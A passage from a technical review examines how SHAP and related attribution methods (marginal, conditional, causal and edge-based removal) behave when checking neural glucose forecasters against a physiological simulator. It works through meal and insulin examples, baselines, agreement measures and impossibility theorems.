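*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) found the same thing in health-survey data from 25,535 people, using a linear model trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index received credit under conditional removal, although it was not an input to the model. In a glucose study, this behaviour would hide a serious fault in the DLinear forecaster, which cannot respond to insulin. DLinear could still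 get a sizeable insulin attribution, because a large dose usually means a large meal.

Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests, on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of human activity, in which marginal removal had the smaller errors. These tests add little evidence because that result was almost guaranteed. They used linear models and took the correct attribution to be the input's weight multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly what marginal removal produces for a linear model, apart from sampling error.

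The dispute is partly about how SHAP should remove inputs. The paper that introduced SHAP defined the value function by conditional removal, then used marginal removal as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think marginal removal was the right choice, and they wanted to stop others from trying to bring it closer to conditional removal.

### Arguments for conditional removal

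Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, made such an improvement by extending one version of SHAP to handle dependent inputs. They warn that treating inputs as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. In their examples, the extended method approximates the true Shapley values more accurately. But by "true" they mean the conditional Shapley values, so each side has measured accuracy against its own definition.

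A second objection is that shuffling one input without regard to the others forces a model to predict for cases unlike its training data (Hooker and Mentch, 2019, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*). Frye and colleagues call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem and consider it the clearest reason to avoid marginal removal.

In one experiment on simulated data, 1% of the records were outliers. Each record had 20 inputs, and in an outlier the first five disagreed with the rest. A program detected the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should have given those five inputs the largest values. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. These failures occurred because marginal removal mixed values from different records, creating new outliers that the program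 also detected. Conditional removal failed far less often.

Frye and colleagues also showed that marginal removal can conceal what a network relies on. They trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, then trained it further to depend less on the entry for sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal attribution for sex fell to zero. It had presumably learned to infer sex from the other entries. Conditional removal gave similar attributions for the two networks.

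The census network and the glucose forecaster need different removal rules because people use them differently. An income predictor receives the records of real people, so two networks that agree on those records will give the same predictions in use, even if their formulas differ. A dosing program feeds its network doses that the person has not taken. Prendin and colleagues' program tried a range of correction boluses after each meal, and the correct and reversed networks would give it opposite advice. Conditional removal is more defensible for an alarm that runs while the person's habits stay the same. In that person's records, a large dose goes with a larger rise, and +20 is what the insulin entry adds to the forecast.

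Frye and colleagues make this interpretation precise by showing that, as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its conditional value function approaches the average outcome among cases that share the known inputs. They checked this on a survey of drug use by training a separate model for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten inputs. Attributions based on the accuracy of these models agreed with the conditional attributions for a single model.

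Hooker and Mentch's title also proposes this kind of remedy, with its claim that measuring a variable's importance "Requires at least One More Model". In the meal example, retraining would not help, because a network trained on insulin alone would learn 20I, a network trained on carbohydrate alone would learn 4C/3, and both would predict every recorded meal perfectly.

More recent proposals restrict how far an input may move. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, say that extrapolation errors occur in all non-trivial approaches to variable importance. They offer three alternatives:

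- a conditional measure of how much a model relies on an input;
- knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the inputs that preserve the correlations between them;
- restricted plots of accumulated local effects, which add up the effects of small changes near recorded values.

Borgonovo and colleagues report that these methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation. However, the methods need some variation in insulin that is independent of meals. If the dose follows the meal exactly, even a small change in insulin alone produces a combination that the records don't contain.

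### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the goal. They recommend marginal removal for learning how a particular model behaves, which they call being true to the model, and conditional removal for learning about the world from the data, which they call being true to the data.

Their example of the first purpose is a bank's model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with average values, starting from the top. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. They explain that this follows mathematically, because in a linear model marginal removal gives the top rank to the input whose replacement changes the output most.

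The second purpose is finding genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional removal recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal removal, because it gave some of the credit to the genes the model had left out. Marginal removal also did better when they used a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while computing the conditional attributions took six hours.

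The choice is difficult for a glucose check because the check concerns both the network and the world. The researcher wants to know what this network does with insulin, which calls for marginal removal, but the standard for comparison is physiology. Conditional removal is not necessarily closer to physiology, because it follows data that reflect this person's habits, in which more insulin goes with higher glucose.

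Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the inputs so that they are independent. In the meal example, one could replace the insulin dose with E, the extra insulin taken beyond the usual ratio. The correct network then becomes (4/3)C − 40E and the reversed network becomes (4/3)C + 20E. For any meal with the usual dose, E is zero, and carbohydrate gets +40 and insulin gets nothing in both networks. The networks now differ only in the effect of E, which cannot be estimated from records with no departures from the ratio. Grouping carbohydrate and insulin, as Aas and colleagues propose for dependent inputs, also gives +40 for both networks, but it hides the disagreement.

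### Causal and edge-based Shapley values

Causal removal uses knowledge of how the inputs influence each other. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) argues that marginal removal ignores these influences and that conditional removal ignores their direction. Its example is a model that receives season and temperature to predict bicycle rentals but uses only temperature. Marginal removal explains the forecast for a 13°C day identically in autumn and winter, although 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Conditional removal uses the correlation between season and temperature but ignores the fact that season affects temperature and not the other way around.

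In the meal example, the carbohydrate determines the dose, so setting the meal to 60 grams also sets the dose to 4 units, and the correct network predicts +80. Setting the dose to 4 units leaves the meal at its average of 30 grams, and the network predicts −40. Averaging over the two orders gives +80 for carbohydrate and −40 for insulin. The carbohydrate value combines +120 for its direct contribution to the forecast and −40 for the insulin dose that comes with it. For the reversed network, causal removal gives +20 for each input. The method therefore distinguishes the two networks and gives the right signs for the correct one.

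These values depend on the assumed direction of influence. If a shared cause, such as a fixed routine, set both the meal and the dose, changing one would not affect the other, and causal removal would give the same values as marginal removal, +120 and −80. If the person took a fixed dose first and then ate to match it, the values for the correct network would be +60 and −20. Heskes and colleagues provide a version for cases where researchers know only part of the causal order. Causal removal also still requires predictions for unseen meals, since setting only the dose pairs 4 units with 30 grams.

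"Asymmetric" Shapley values use only the orders that reveal causes before their effects. The meal always comes before the insulin, so the method stays within the recorded data and never requires a prediction for insulin without its meal. However, it assigns +40 to carbohydrate and zero to insulin in both networks.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to the arrows of a causal diagram instead of directly to the inputs. The meal example has arrows from carbohydrate to insulin, from carbohydrate to the forecast, and from insulin to the forecast. The method, DAG-SHAP, switches the arrows one at a time from typical values to their actual values, and repeats this for every order in which the arrows into an input come before the arrows out of it. It averages the change in the forecast from switching each arrow, then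 gives each input the credit for the arrows that start from it.

In the correct network, the arrow from carbohydrate to the forecast gets +120 and the arrow from carbohydrate to insulin gets −80. In the reversed network, they get 0 and +40. The arrow from insulin to the forecast gets zero in both networks because the meal fully determined the dose. If the person had taken 5 units with the same meal, that arrow would have received −40 in the correct network and +20 in the reversed one for the extra unit.

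The table lists the attributions for the 60-gram meal with 4 units of insulin. The fixed baseline is no food and no insulin, so the attributions relative to it add up to +80.

| Removal rule | Correct network: carbohydrate | Correct network: insulin | Reversed network: carbohydrate | Reversed network: insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +120 | −80 | 0 | +40 |
| Conditional | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
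| Fixed baseline | +240 | −160 | 0 | +80 |
| Causal | +80 | −40 | +20 | +20 |
| Causal, meal always first | +40 | 0 | +40 | 0 |
| Edge-based, totals per input | +40 | 0 | +40 | 0 |

With the edge-based method, a researcher could detect the reversed network from the separate arrows but not from the totals. The arrows show the reversal because this method also runs the network on unseen pairs of insulin and meal values. For instance, switching on only the arrow from carbohydrate to insulin combines a 4-unit dose with an average meal.

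Sun and colleagues say that theirs is the only method with all four properties they consider essential, but they chose and defined these properties themselves. Their numerical example is also flawed. The first input is uniform between 0 and 1, the second is the first plus another number drawn the same way, and the output is the larger of the two. For inputs of 1 and 2, they report edge-based values of 1.5 and 0.5, and argue that the first input deserves more credit because it also drives the second. But their calculation starts from an output of zero and later averages over the inputs' full ranges. Starting from the true average output, which is 1, and recomputing those averages gives each input 0.5. Ordinary causal removal gives 0.25 and 0.75, so the edge-based method does move credit towards the first input, but by less than they report.

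### Neighbouring readings

Glucose forecasters have many dependent inputs besides meals and insulin doses. CGM readings five minutes apart are nearly equal, and marginal removal can replace one of them with a value from another day. A trace of 150, 152 and 154 mg/dL might become 150, 90 and 154, which falls by 60 mg/dL and rises by 64 within ten minutes. When Kushner and colleagues searched for violations, they allowed consecutive readings to differ by at most 25 mg/dL.

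Attributions for single readings are also hard to interpret. Suppose a network forecasts glucose as the latest reading plus three times the latest change. The last two readings are 155 and 160, and the average is 140. The forecast is 175, and marginal removal gives the latest reading +80 and the one before it −45. The negative value is correct for this formula, because a lower earlier reading would have meant a steeper rise, but a reader could easily conclude that high glucose lowers the forecast. As a group, the two readings get +35.

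Grouping neighbouring time steps makes the replaced values more realistic and reduces the number of combinations. One could divide a four-hour record into one group for glucose, four hourly groups each for insulin and carbohydrate, and three for everything else. These 12 groups have 4,096 combinations, and a computer can evaluate all of them.

Removing inputs in hourly groups loses detail about timing. In Emerson and colleagues' original network, insulin raised the forecast shortly after a dose and lowered it at 45 to 55 minutes. An hourly group would have merged the two effects and could have hidden the later, correct one.

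### Insulin on board and other derived inputs

Some inputs, such as insulin on board, are calculated from others. With the Hovorka model's time constant of 55 minutes, a 4-unit dose taken half an hour ago leaves about 3.6 units of insulin on board. If the software replaces the insulin on board with a value from another record but keeps the dose, the network may receive a record that no patient or simulator could produce, with 4 units taken half an hour ago and none left to act.

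Derived inputs also share attribution with the inputs they are computed from. If a network relied entirely on insulin on board, the doses themselves would have an attribution of zero under marginal removal, and a curve of attributions by dose time would suggest that insulin has no effect.

Emerson and colleagues avoided both problems by leaving out the estimates of active insulin and food. This removed the impossible pairings of doses and activity, and meant that any effect of insulin had to appear in the doses. The step was reasonable, but the remaining inputs were still not independent.

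Meals and boluses were the most important remaining pair. Their rank correlation was 0.32, but the association at mealtimes is probably much stronger if that figure covers all five-minute steps, most of which contain no food. The insulin inputs also still overlapped, because one was the latest basal rate and another was all insulin delivered since the previous step, including basal insulin. At 1.2 units an hour, a pump delivers 0.1 units in five minutes, so a record with that rate and a total of zero is impossible.

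To leave out inputs, Emerson and colleagues presumably had to train a second version of the network. The attribution curves would then describe a different network from the one whose accuracy they compared with the Hovorka model.

It is better to keep the derived inputs and recalculate them. The software would replace only the doses and meals, compute insulin on board from the new doses, and pass the complete record to the network. The attributions would then describe the original network and would include both a dose's direct effect on the prediction and its effect through insulin on board. Zhang and colleagues took the same precaution in their response test.

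This would leave the dependence between meals and boluses in place. Because of that dependence, conditional removal could produce a false rise like the one in Emerson and colleagues' insulin curve, even from a correct network. However, they describe their method as an extension of one by Sundararajan and colleagues, probably integrated gradients, which does not use conditional removal. The rise is therefore more likely to come from the network itself, though the method may have measured it at combinations of inputs that were rare or absent in its training data.

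### Zero as a baseline

Replacing an input with a fixed baseline avoids random replacements but requires a sensible reference value, and zero is often a poor one. Chen (2022) notes in *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* that multiplying an input by its weight in a linear model implicitly compares the input with zero, even though the attribution looks neutral.

For a bolus or a meal, zero means that the person took no bolus or ate nothing, but for basal insulin it means that the pump stopped. In the example, a steady 0.8 units an hour adds up to 3.2 units over four hours and would get an attribution of −128 mg/dL against a zero baseline, even on a night when nothing unusual happened. If the baseline were the person's normal rate, the attribution would be zero on such a night and nonzero only when the pump departed from its usual delivery.

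Emerson and colleagues accounted for this difference when preparing their data by setting missing boluses and carbohydrate to zero but filling in missing basal rates with the person's default for that time of day. Default rates made up about half of all insulin actions in the dataset, so treating them as zero would have been a large error. The same reasoning applies when an attribution method fills in a removed input.

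If the researcher has rescaled each input to have an average of zero, as is common in training, a zero for bolus insulin means the average dose over all time steps rather than no dose. For someone who takes 20 units a day in boluses, that is about 0.07 units every five minutes, and no one takes boluses this way.

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, describe similar problems in forecasts of electricity use. If the baseline is an ordinary working day, for example, every ordinary working day gets a holiday attribution of zero. They could find no meaningful baseline for the day of the week.

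### Masking inputs during training

Hertel and colleagues' forecaster, SHAPformer, can run with inputs missing, so it needs no replacement values. It is a transformer, a network that combines information from many inputs by giving each a weight, known as attention. To remove an input, the program sets that input's attention weight to zero, so none of its information reaches later layers. During training, the program randomly masks each group of inputs half the time, so the network learns to forecast from whatever remains.

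SHAPformer puts each of the past seven days of electricity use in its own group and gives every other variable a single group of its own. With 13 groups, it runs all 8,192 combinations and calculates each group's exact Shapley value in less than a second. Training with masking took two to thirteen times as long as training the comparison networks. SHAPformer's forecast errors were slightly higher than a standard transformer's on two datasets and lower on a third.

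On simulated data with known attributions, SHAPformer's average error for single forecasts was 0.016, compared with 0.049 for the next best method. When Hertel and colleagues calculated the known attributions, they did not replace an input if another known input determined it. This choice favours methods that follow the correlations in the data, and they acknowledge that faithful explanations of a particular model could differ from these known attributions. SHAPformer's importance rankings varied more between training runs than those of the other SHAP methods.

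The SHAPformer paper argues that its method is true to both the model and the data. It is true to the model in that it uses forecasts the network really makes when an input is masked. In the meal example, though, the network would learn to make the same forecast whichever input is masked. With the meal masked and a dose of 4 units visible, the best forecast is +80, because that is what always follows 4 units in the records. With the dose masked and 60 grams visible, it is again +80. The attributions would therefore be +20 and +20, as with conditional removal, and would not show whether the network's forecast would fall if the person took an extra unit.

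The design would also need to change for glucose. When Hertel and colleagues mask a past day's electricity use, the network loses that day's other variables too. They assume that once the electricity use is masked, those variables have a negligible effect on the forecast. This may be reasonable for last week's weather, but a glucose check needs to examine insulin and food from the past few hours, and masking the earlier glucose readings would remove them too.

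### Simulating the unseen pairs

Marginal removal is the most informative of these rules for a network that will choose doses, provided that the network's predictions are reliable for unseen pairs of meal and insulin dose. Researchers cannot check this with patient records, but they can use a simulator to give a virtual patient 60 grams of carbohydrate with 2 units of insulin and compare the resulting glucose with the network's forecast. If the equations give +160 in the example and the network predicts +40, the network is wrong at a point that the attribution depends on. If the two agree across many such pairs, the objection about extrapolation is much weaker for that network and those inputs.

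The check should use the same pairs of records that the attribution software creates. One can save each altered record that the software sends to the network and simulate those that a body could produce. A body could not produce some of them, such as a record with a dose but no corresponding insulin on board, or one whose glucose trace jumps by 60 mg/dL and back. In these cases, the inputs should be recalculated or grouped before computing the attributions. It would also help to keep the glucose history fixed and remove only the doses and meals, which a person can change.

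Researchers can also add simulated pairs to the training data. If virtual patients receive doses chosen at random, independently of their meals, then 60 grams comes with 2 units on average, and conditional removal gives the same values as marginal removal, +120 and −80 for the correct network. The reversed network no longer fits, because it predicts +40 for 60 grams with 2 units and the simulator gives +160. Researchers could gradually weaken the correlation between dose and meal to see how much independent variation a network needs to learn the right roles of insulin and meals, and how much the removal rules still disagree at that point.

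## What to compare with the simulator, and what agreement proves

After choosing a removal rule, an evaluator still has to choose what to compare the attributions with. Shapley values can differ from the simulator's response curve, the obvious comparison, even when a network has learned the simulator's equations perfectly, because the two measure different things. The response curve is the change in glucose over time that follows one added dose.

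Suppose each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL and the background doses average 2 units. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proves that a linear model's SHAP values depend on each input's distance from its background average, so a dose of 4 units gets −80 mg/dL and a dose of 1 unit gets +40 mg/dL. The response curve instead shows the effect of a slightly larger dose, and one more unit would lower glucose by 40 mg/dL in both cases.

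The time axes also differ. A response curve follows one dose through the hours after it, whereas a forecaster's attributions concern one forecast and many doses given at different times. A researcher who plots the attributions by dose age has to assume that a dose given an hour ago has the same effect now as a dose given now will have in an hour. This assumption fails if the person's sensitivity to insulin changes during the day.

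### Direct and total effects

Most glucose forecasters receive past glucose readings as well as past doses. By the time of the forecast, the readings already reflect much of an old dose's effect, so the attribution to the dose covers only its *direct effect*, the part not already reflected in the readings. The simulator's response curve gives the *total effect*, which includes the fall in glucose that has already happened.

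Take a night on which only one dose moves glucose. Each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL in total, at a rate proportional to its absorption in the Hovorka chain with a time constant of 55 minutes. Write Gₜ for the latest reading, U for the dose and aₖ for the share of it that acts in the k-th five-minute step. Two forecasters predict the next reading:

A: Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ − 40·aₖ·U

B: Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + (Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁) − 40·(aₖ − aₖ₋₁)·U

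Forecaster A subtracts the fall in glucose expected over the next five minutes. Forecaster B extends the latest trend, then corrects for the insulin's action speeding up or slowing down. Both make the same correct forecasts for this night, but their direct effects differ. The table gives the effects, in mg/dL, of one unit of insulin.

| Minutes since the dose | Total effect so far | Direct effect in A | Direct effect in B |
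|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −4.2 | −1.19 | −0.09 |
| 55 | −10.6 | −1.34 | 0.00 |
| 110 | −23.8 | −0.96 | +0.05 |
| 180 | −33.5 | −0.44 | +0.03 |

After 55 minutes, the insulin's action weakens, so extending the trend predicts too large a fall, and B corrects upwards. A sound forecaster can therefore give old insulin a positive attribution.

This affects how to read the curves published by Emerson and colleagues. They used the Hovorka activity curves as their standard, which show a rate of action and so suit a forecaster like A. But their network also received past glucose and could have extended the trend like B. With food absorption peaking at 40 minutes, B would give a meal a negative direct effect from about then on. The negative values for carbohydrate at 50 and 95 minutes are therefore weaker evidence of a fault than they appear. So is the small rise about 210 minutes after insulin, which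 Emerson and colleagues tentatively attributed to the insulin running out before the food. The rise five minutes after an insulin dose is still a fault, because both A and B give insulin a negative effect at five minutes.

A researcher can avoid the problem by examining only doses given after the last glucose reading. No reading reflects those doses yet, so their direct and total effects are the same. Namazi and Shakeri's response test on their neural forecasters did this, changing only insulin given after the last reading. Their linear model, ARIMAX, predicts only one step at a time, so they fed each prediction back in as the next reading. This also recovers the total effect, though errors can build up, as they did in the networks Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

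### Why signed averages cancel

Researchers often average attributions over many records to find an input's overall effect. If the records come from the same population as the background data, the signed average is zero for every input, whatever the network has learned.

Suppose that 10% of records contain a 4-unit bolus and the rest contain none, so the average is 0.4 units. If a network's forecast falls by 40 mg/dL per unit, the attribution is −144 mg/dL for the bolus and +16 mg/dL for its absence. The average attribution is 0.1 × (−144) + 0.9 × 16 = 0. If the forecast rose by 40 mg/dL per unit instead, the signs would reverse and the average would still be zero.

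Under conditional removal, the population average of v(S) equals the average forecast whichever inputs S contains, so revealing another input does not change v(S) on average.

Under marginal removal, the population average of v(S) is the mean forecast for records that take the inputs in S from one random person and the rest from another. Both people come from the same population, so swapping them doesn't change this mean, and v(S) has the same average as v for the inputs outside S. The Shapley formula includes the gain from adding input j to S and the gain from adding j to T, the set of all inputs other than j that are not in S. Because of this symmetry, the two gains have equal and opposite averages. The formula gives them equal weight, so they cancel on average, and the average attribution of j is zero for any model, including one with interactions.

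A fixed baseline does not have this effect. With a baseline bolus of zero, the attributions in the example average −16 for the correct network and +16 for the reversed one.

Emerson and colleagues calibrated and tested SHAP on the same random sample, so an average over all of it would have been uninformative. They describe their figures as mean effects after a dose or a meal, so they presumably selected the steps with one. That works for meals, but for insulin it depends on what counts as a dose, because a pump delivers some basal insulin at most steps. If every delivery counted, the selection would include nearly all the data, and the overall figure of +0.08 would be little evidence about the network. A basal delivery is also smaller than the average delivery, which includes boluses, so its SHAP value would be positive for a correct network. The change of sign between 5 and 50 minutes is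 better evidence, because a choice of steps that shifted the average would tend to shift it in the same direction at both times.

The slope of the attributions against dose solves both problems. In the bolus example, the slope is (−144 − 16)/4 = −40 mg/dL per unit, which a researcher can compare directly with a simulator and which does not depend on the average background dose. The scatter around the line still matters. If 4-unit doses have very different attributions in different records, the effect depends on something else, such as the meal, and one slope cannot describe it.

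### Measures of agreement

After choosing the right quantities, one still needs a score for how well two curves agree. Emerson and colleagues used dynamic time warping, which matches each point on one curve with one or more points on the other, in order, to minimize the total difference. They chose it because it allows for delays, but delays are among the errors that a check of insulin should detect.

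Suppose the simulator's attributions at five successive 20-minute steps are 0, 0, −4, −2 and 0 mg/dL. The table compares the attributions of three faulty networks with these values.

| Network's attributions | Time of largest fall | Rank correlation across steps | Warping distance | Sum of absolute gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −4, −2, 0, 0 | 20 minutes early | 0.13 | 0 | 8 |
| 0, 0, −2, −1, 0 | Correct | 1.00 | 3 | 3 |
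| +3, 0, −4, −2, 0 | Correct | 0.92 | 3 | 3 |

Dynamic time warping gives the first network a perfect score even though the network has the insulin acting 20 minutes early. Limiting how far the matching can shift the curves, say to five minutes, would reduce this problem.

Rank correlation detects the timing error but not the second network's halving of insulin's effect, which would change the doses a program recommends. Comparing peak times would not reveal the third network's false early rise, because its peak time is correct. Emerson and colleagues' own network had a similar fault, with the largest fall near the expected time but a rise just after the dose. Sign agreement would detect that rise but not the second network's halved effect.

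Ranking whole inputs, rather than time steps, is even less reliable when the inputs are strongly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete under such collinearity. Meals and boluses are correlated in this way, so two training runs on the same records could easily produce opposite rankings of them.

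The simplest and most useful measure is the signed difference from the simulator at each time step, in mg/dL. It can be averaged over dosing events or plotted against the dose. If a single number is needed, the sum of absolute differences at least penalises errors of timing, size and direction.

### A like-for-like check

Even the plain gap means little if the software handled the network and the simulator differently. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background data changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. If the background doses average 2 units for the network and 3 for the simulator, a 4-unit dose gets an attribution of −80 for the network and −40 for the simulator, even when both respond identically to insulin. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists five choices that determine an attribution and asks researchers to report them: the value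 function, the reference, the path between reference and input, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. For a fair comparison, whichever of these the method uses must be the same for the network and the simulator.

For a network that accepts a plan of future doses and meals, the check could go as follows:

1. Choose a forecast time, such as two hours ahead, and vary only the doses and meals after the last glucose reading.
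2. Turn the simulator into a function of the same inputs. It starts from the body's state at the last reading, follows the plan and returns glucose at the forecast time.
3. Use the same background plans, removal rule and random draws for both functions.
4. Compute both sets of attributions and subtract the simulator's from the network's, input by input.
5. Repeat this for many records and plot the gaps against the dose, separately for doses with and without food.

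The amount of computation is manageable. Four hourly groups for insulin and four for carbohydrate give 256 combinations, so with 100 background plans, each record needs at most 25,600 simulator runs.

The gap from step 4 has a precise meaning. Call the network f and the simulator g. For any set S of known inputs, a removal rule takes an average over the same replacement values for both, so

v_f(S) − v_g(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)] − E[g(x_S, X_R)] = E[(f − g)(x_S, X_R)]

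This is the value function of f − g, the network's error relative to the simulator. Shapley values are weighted sums of such terms, and therefore

φ(f) − φ(g) = φ(f − g)

If f is the neural model and g is the simulator, the difference between their attributions equals the attribution of the model's error, f − g. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists this property, linearity, among the axioms for attribution methods, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) keep it in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* while criticising other axioms. Integrated gradients also has it if both functions use the same reference. With sampled SHAP values, the equality is exact only if both calculations use the same samples, which running SHAP once on f − g guarantees.

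The simulator computes 4C − 40I and the reversed network computes 20I, so the network's error is 60I − 4C. For the person who always matches one unit of insulin to 15 grams of carbohydrate, this error is zero at every recorded meal. For a meal of 60 grams with 4 units, compared with an average of 30 grams with 2 units, marginal removal attributes −120 of the error to carbohydrate and +120 to insulin. These values equal the network's attributions (0 and +40) minus the simulator's (+120 and −80). Comparing attributions under marginal removal therefore reveals a fault that prediction error on the records cannot. Under conditional removal, both differences are zero, so the comparison misses the fault.

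### The simulator's hidden state

Step 2 is the hardest, because a simulator's forecast depends on quantities that aren't among the network's inputs, such as the amounts of insulin and food still in each compartment. These amounts can differ between two people with the same four-hour record. If one of them took 8 units of insulin five hours ago, before the record began, about 0.22 units are still under the skin. At 40 mg/dL per unit, that would lower glucose by about 9 mg/dL more than the network could predict from its inputs.

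A fair comparison averages the simulator's forecast over hidden states that are plausible given the glucose, doses and meals up to the last reading. One can simulate many longer histories, keep those that approximately reproduce the record, and run the same plan from each. The new dose must not influence which states are kept, because in real records a large dose may be a clue that glucose is about to rise. Selecting states by the dose would bring this misleading association back into the forecast used for comparison.

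Doses given before the last reading are harder to check. In a simulator with known settings, a larger dose two hours ago would have lowered the readings since then. If the researcher changes the dose but keeps the readings, the inputs describe a different body, perhaps one that also absorbed more food or responded less to insulin. The direct effect of the dose then depends on which explanation the researcher picks. This is another reason to restrict the check to doses after the last reading, for which the simulator gives one result from each starting state.

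Averaging over states also hides risk. If the same plan leads to 60 mg/dL from one plausible state and 140 from another, the average is 100, which looks safe. A network that predicts 100 agrees with the simulator as well as its inputs allow, but a dosing program would need to account for the possibility of 60.

### Matching attributions with the wrong slope

A careful like-for-like check can still pass a network that would be dangerous to use. Return to a single insulin input, with a reference dose of 2 units and an actual dose of 4. The simulator's glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit. Suppose the network's forecast differs from it by

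error = 30(I − 2)(I − 4)

The attribution is the forecast at 4 units of insulin minus the forecast at 2. The network's error is zero at both doses, so the network and the simulator both attribute −80 mg/dL to insulin. But the slope of the error is 30(2I − 6), which is +60 mg/dL per unit at 4 units. The network's slope there is −40 + 60 = +20 mg/dL per unit, so a little more insulin raises its forecast. The table gives the change in glucose from its level with 2 units.

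| Insulin (units) | Simulator (mg/dL) | Network (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −40 | −70 |
| 4 | −80 | −80 |
| 5 | −120 | −30 |
| 6 | −160 | +80 |

The network's forecast is lowest at a dose of about 3.7 units, so a program that used the network to bring down a very high reading would never give more than that within this range.

A larger background does not prevent this. *Shapley Flow* (2020) explains that one can compute attributions against each background record separately and average them. If the background doses are 1 and 3 units, an error of 24(I − 1.5)(I − 4) averages zero over the background and is zero at 4 units, so the attributions match. But the error adds 60 to the slope at 4 units, so the network's slope there is again +20.

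Errors can also cancel when Shapley values average over the orders in which the inputs are revealed. The two-input forecaster used earlier to introduce Shapley values predicted 120 mg/dL with neither input known, 200 with the meal alone, 90 with insulin alone and 150 with both. Suppose these predictions come from the simulator, and a network gives 120, 230, 120 and 150 for the same four cases. The network's attribution for the meal is the average of 110 and 30, or +70, and its attribution for insulin is the average of 0 and −80, or −40. Both match the simulator's attributions. But if the missing meal stands for no food, the network predicts that a correction bolus without food has no effect on glucose.

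Agreement at many doses is stronger evidence. Because the attributions add up to the change in the forecast, a match on every input of a record means that the network's error on that record equals its average error over the background. If this holds at every dose in a range, the error is constant there and the slopes must match too. A comparison at 5 units would reveal the quadratic error above, since the gap there is +90. But a record with 5 units may not exist, and creating one and running the network on it is already a response test.

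### The impossibility theorems

The quadratic example is a simple case of the theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues proved. Its conditions concern the method, the models and the question:

- The method is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the change in the forecast.
- The method is linear in a narrower sense than the one used for the gap. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.
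- The class of models is rich enough that a model can change near the explained input without its attributions changing.
- The question concerns the model's behaviour near that input, such as whether the forecast rises with insulin.

Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal removal both meet the conditions on the method. The result applies to anyone who judges the model's behaviour from its attributions alone. The worst-case share of faulty models that the person catches and the worst-case share of sound models that the person passes add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

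In the quadratic example, the sound model and the faulty one both give insulin an attribution of −80, so this attribution can't be used to distinguish them. Rejecting models with this attribution rules out the sound one along with the faulty one, and accepting them lets both through. Deciding by coin toss gives both models the same chance of rejection, so the share of sound models rejected and the share of faulty models accepted still add up to 1.

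Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, takes more runs the rarer the fault is. If 5% of the altered inputs would expose the fault, 60 random ones miss it about 5% of the time, because 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. If only one in a thousand would, reaching the same miss rate takes about 3,000 inputs. A network can still run that many quickly, but a rarer fault may need a search like the one Kushner and colleagues used.

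*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It starts with all the models that could have produced a given prediction and keeps those that also have the given explanation. The explanation is informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, where complexity is measured by how well a set's members can fit random labels. SHAP values are informative in this sense for shallow decision trees, but not for decision trees in general. This result does not automatically apply to a glucose network, but the suggested remedies do. A developer can show that the model is smooth or simple, or supply an explanation that holds throughout a region and not just at one point.

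Taimeskhanov and Garreau make the role of smoothness explicit. They show that a complete and linear method that gives unused inputs zero produces roughly the slope multiplied by the distance from the reference. Under an added continuity condition, the model's curvature limits the remainder. For a single input x with reference b and attribution φ, the corresponding limit is

| slope at x − φ/(x − b) | ≤ M·|x − b| / 2

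where M is the largest curvature between b and x. In the quadratic example, M is 60 and the doses are 2 units apart, so the slope at 4 units can differ from −40 by up to 60. The true slope, +20, is exactly at that limit. If one could prove that the curvature stays below 40, an attribution of −80 would guarantee a falling forecast. Limits on the signs of the weights, as in Kushner and colleagues' third network, achieve the same directly, and a matching attribution then adds information about size.

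Another response is to build methods that do not meet the theorem's conditions. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes one whose attributions do not have to add up to the prediction, and cites the theorem as a main reason for the design. The theorem no longer proves that such a method fails, but that does not show that the method works. The like-for-like gap is interpretable because it is the attribution of the error, and this would no longer hold if the method also gave up linearity across models.

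Some practitioners think that critics ask too much. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* calls the refusal to use imperfect methods "explainability perfectionism" and accepts the criticisms mainly as guidance for research. This defence is reasonable where nothing better is available, but it is less persuasive for the direction of insulin's effect, which a researcher can check by running the network again with a larger dose.

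### Conclusions that need a response test

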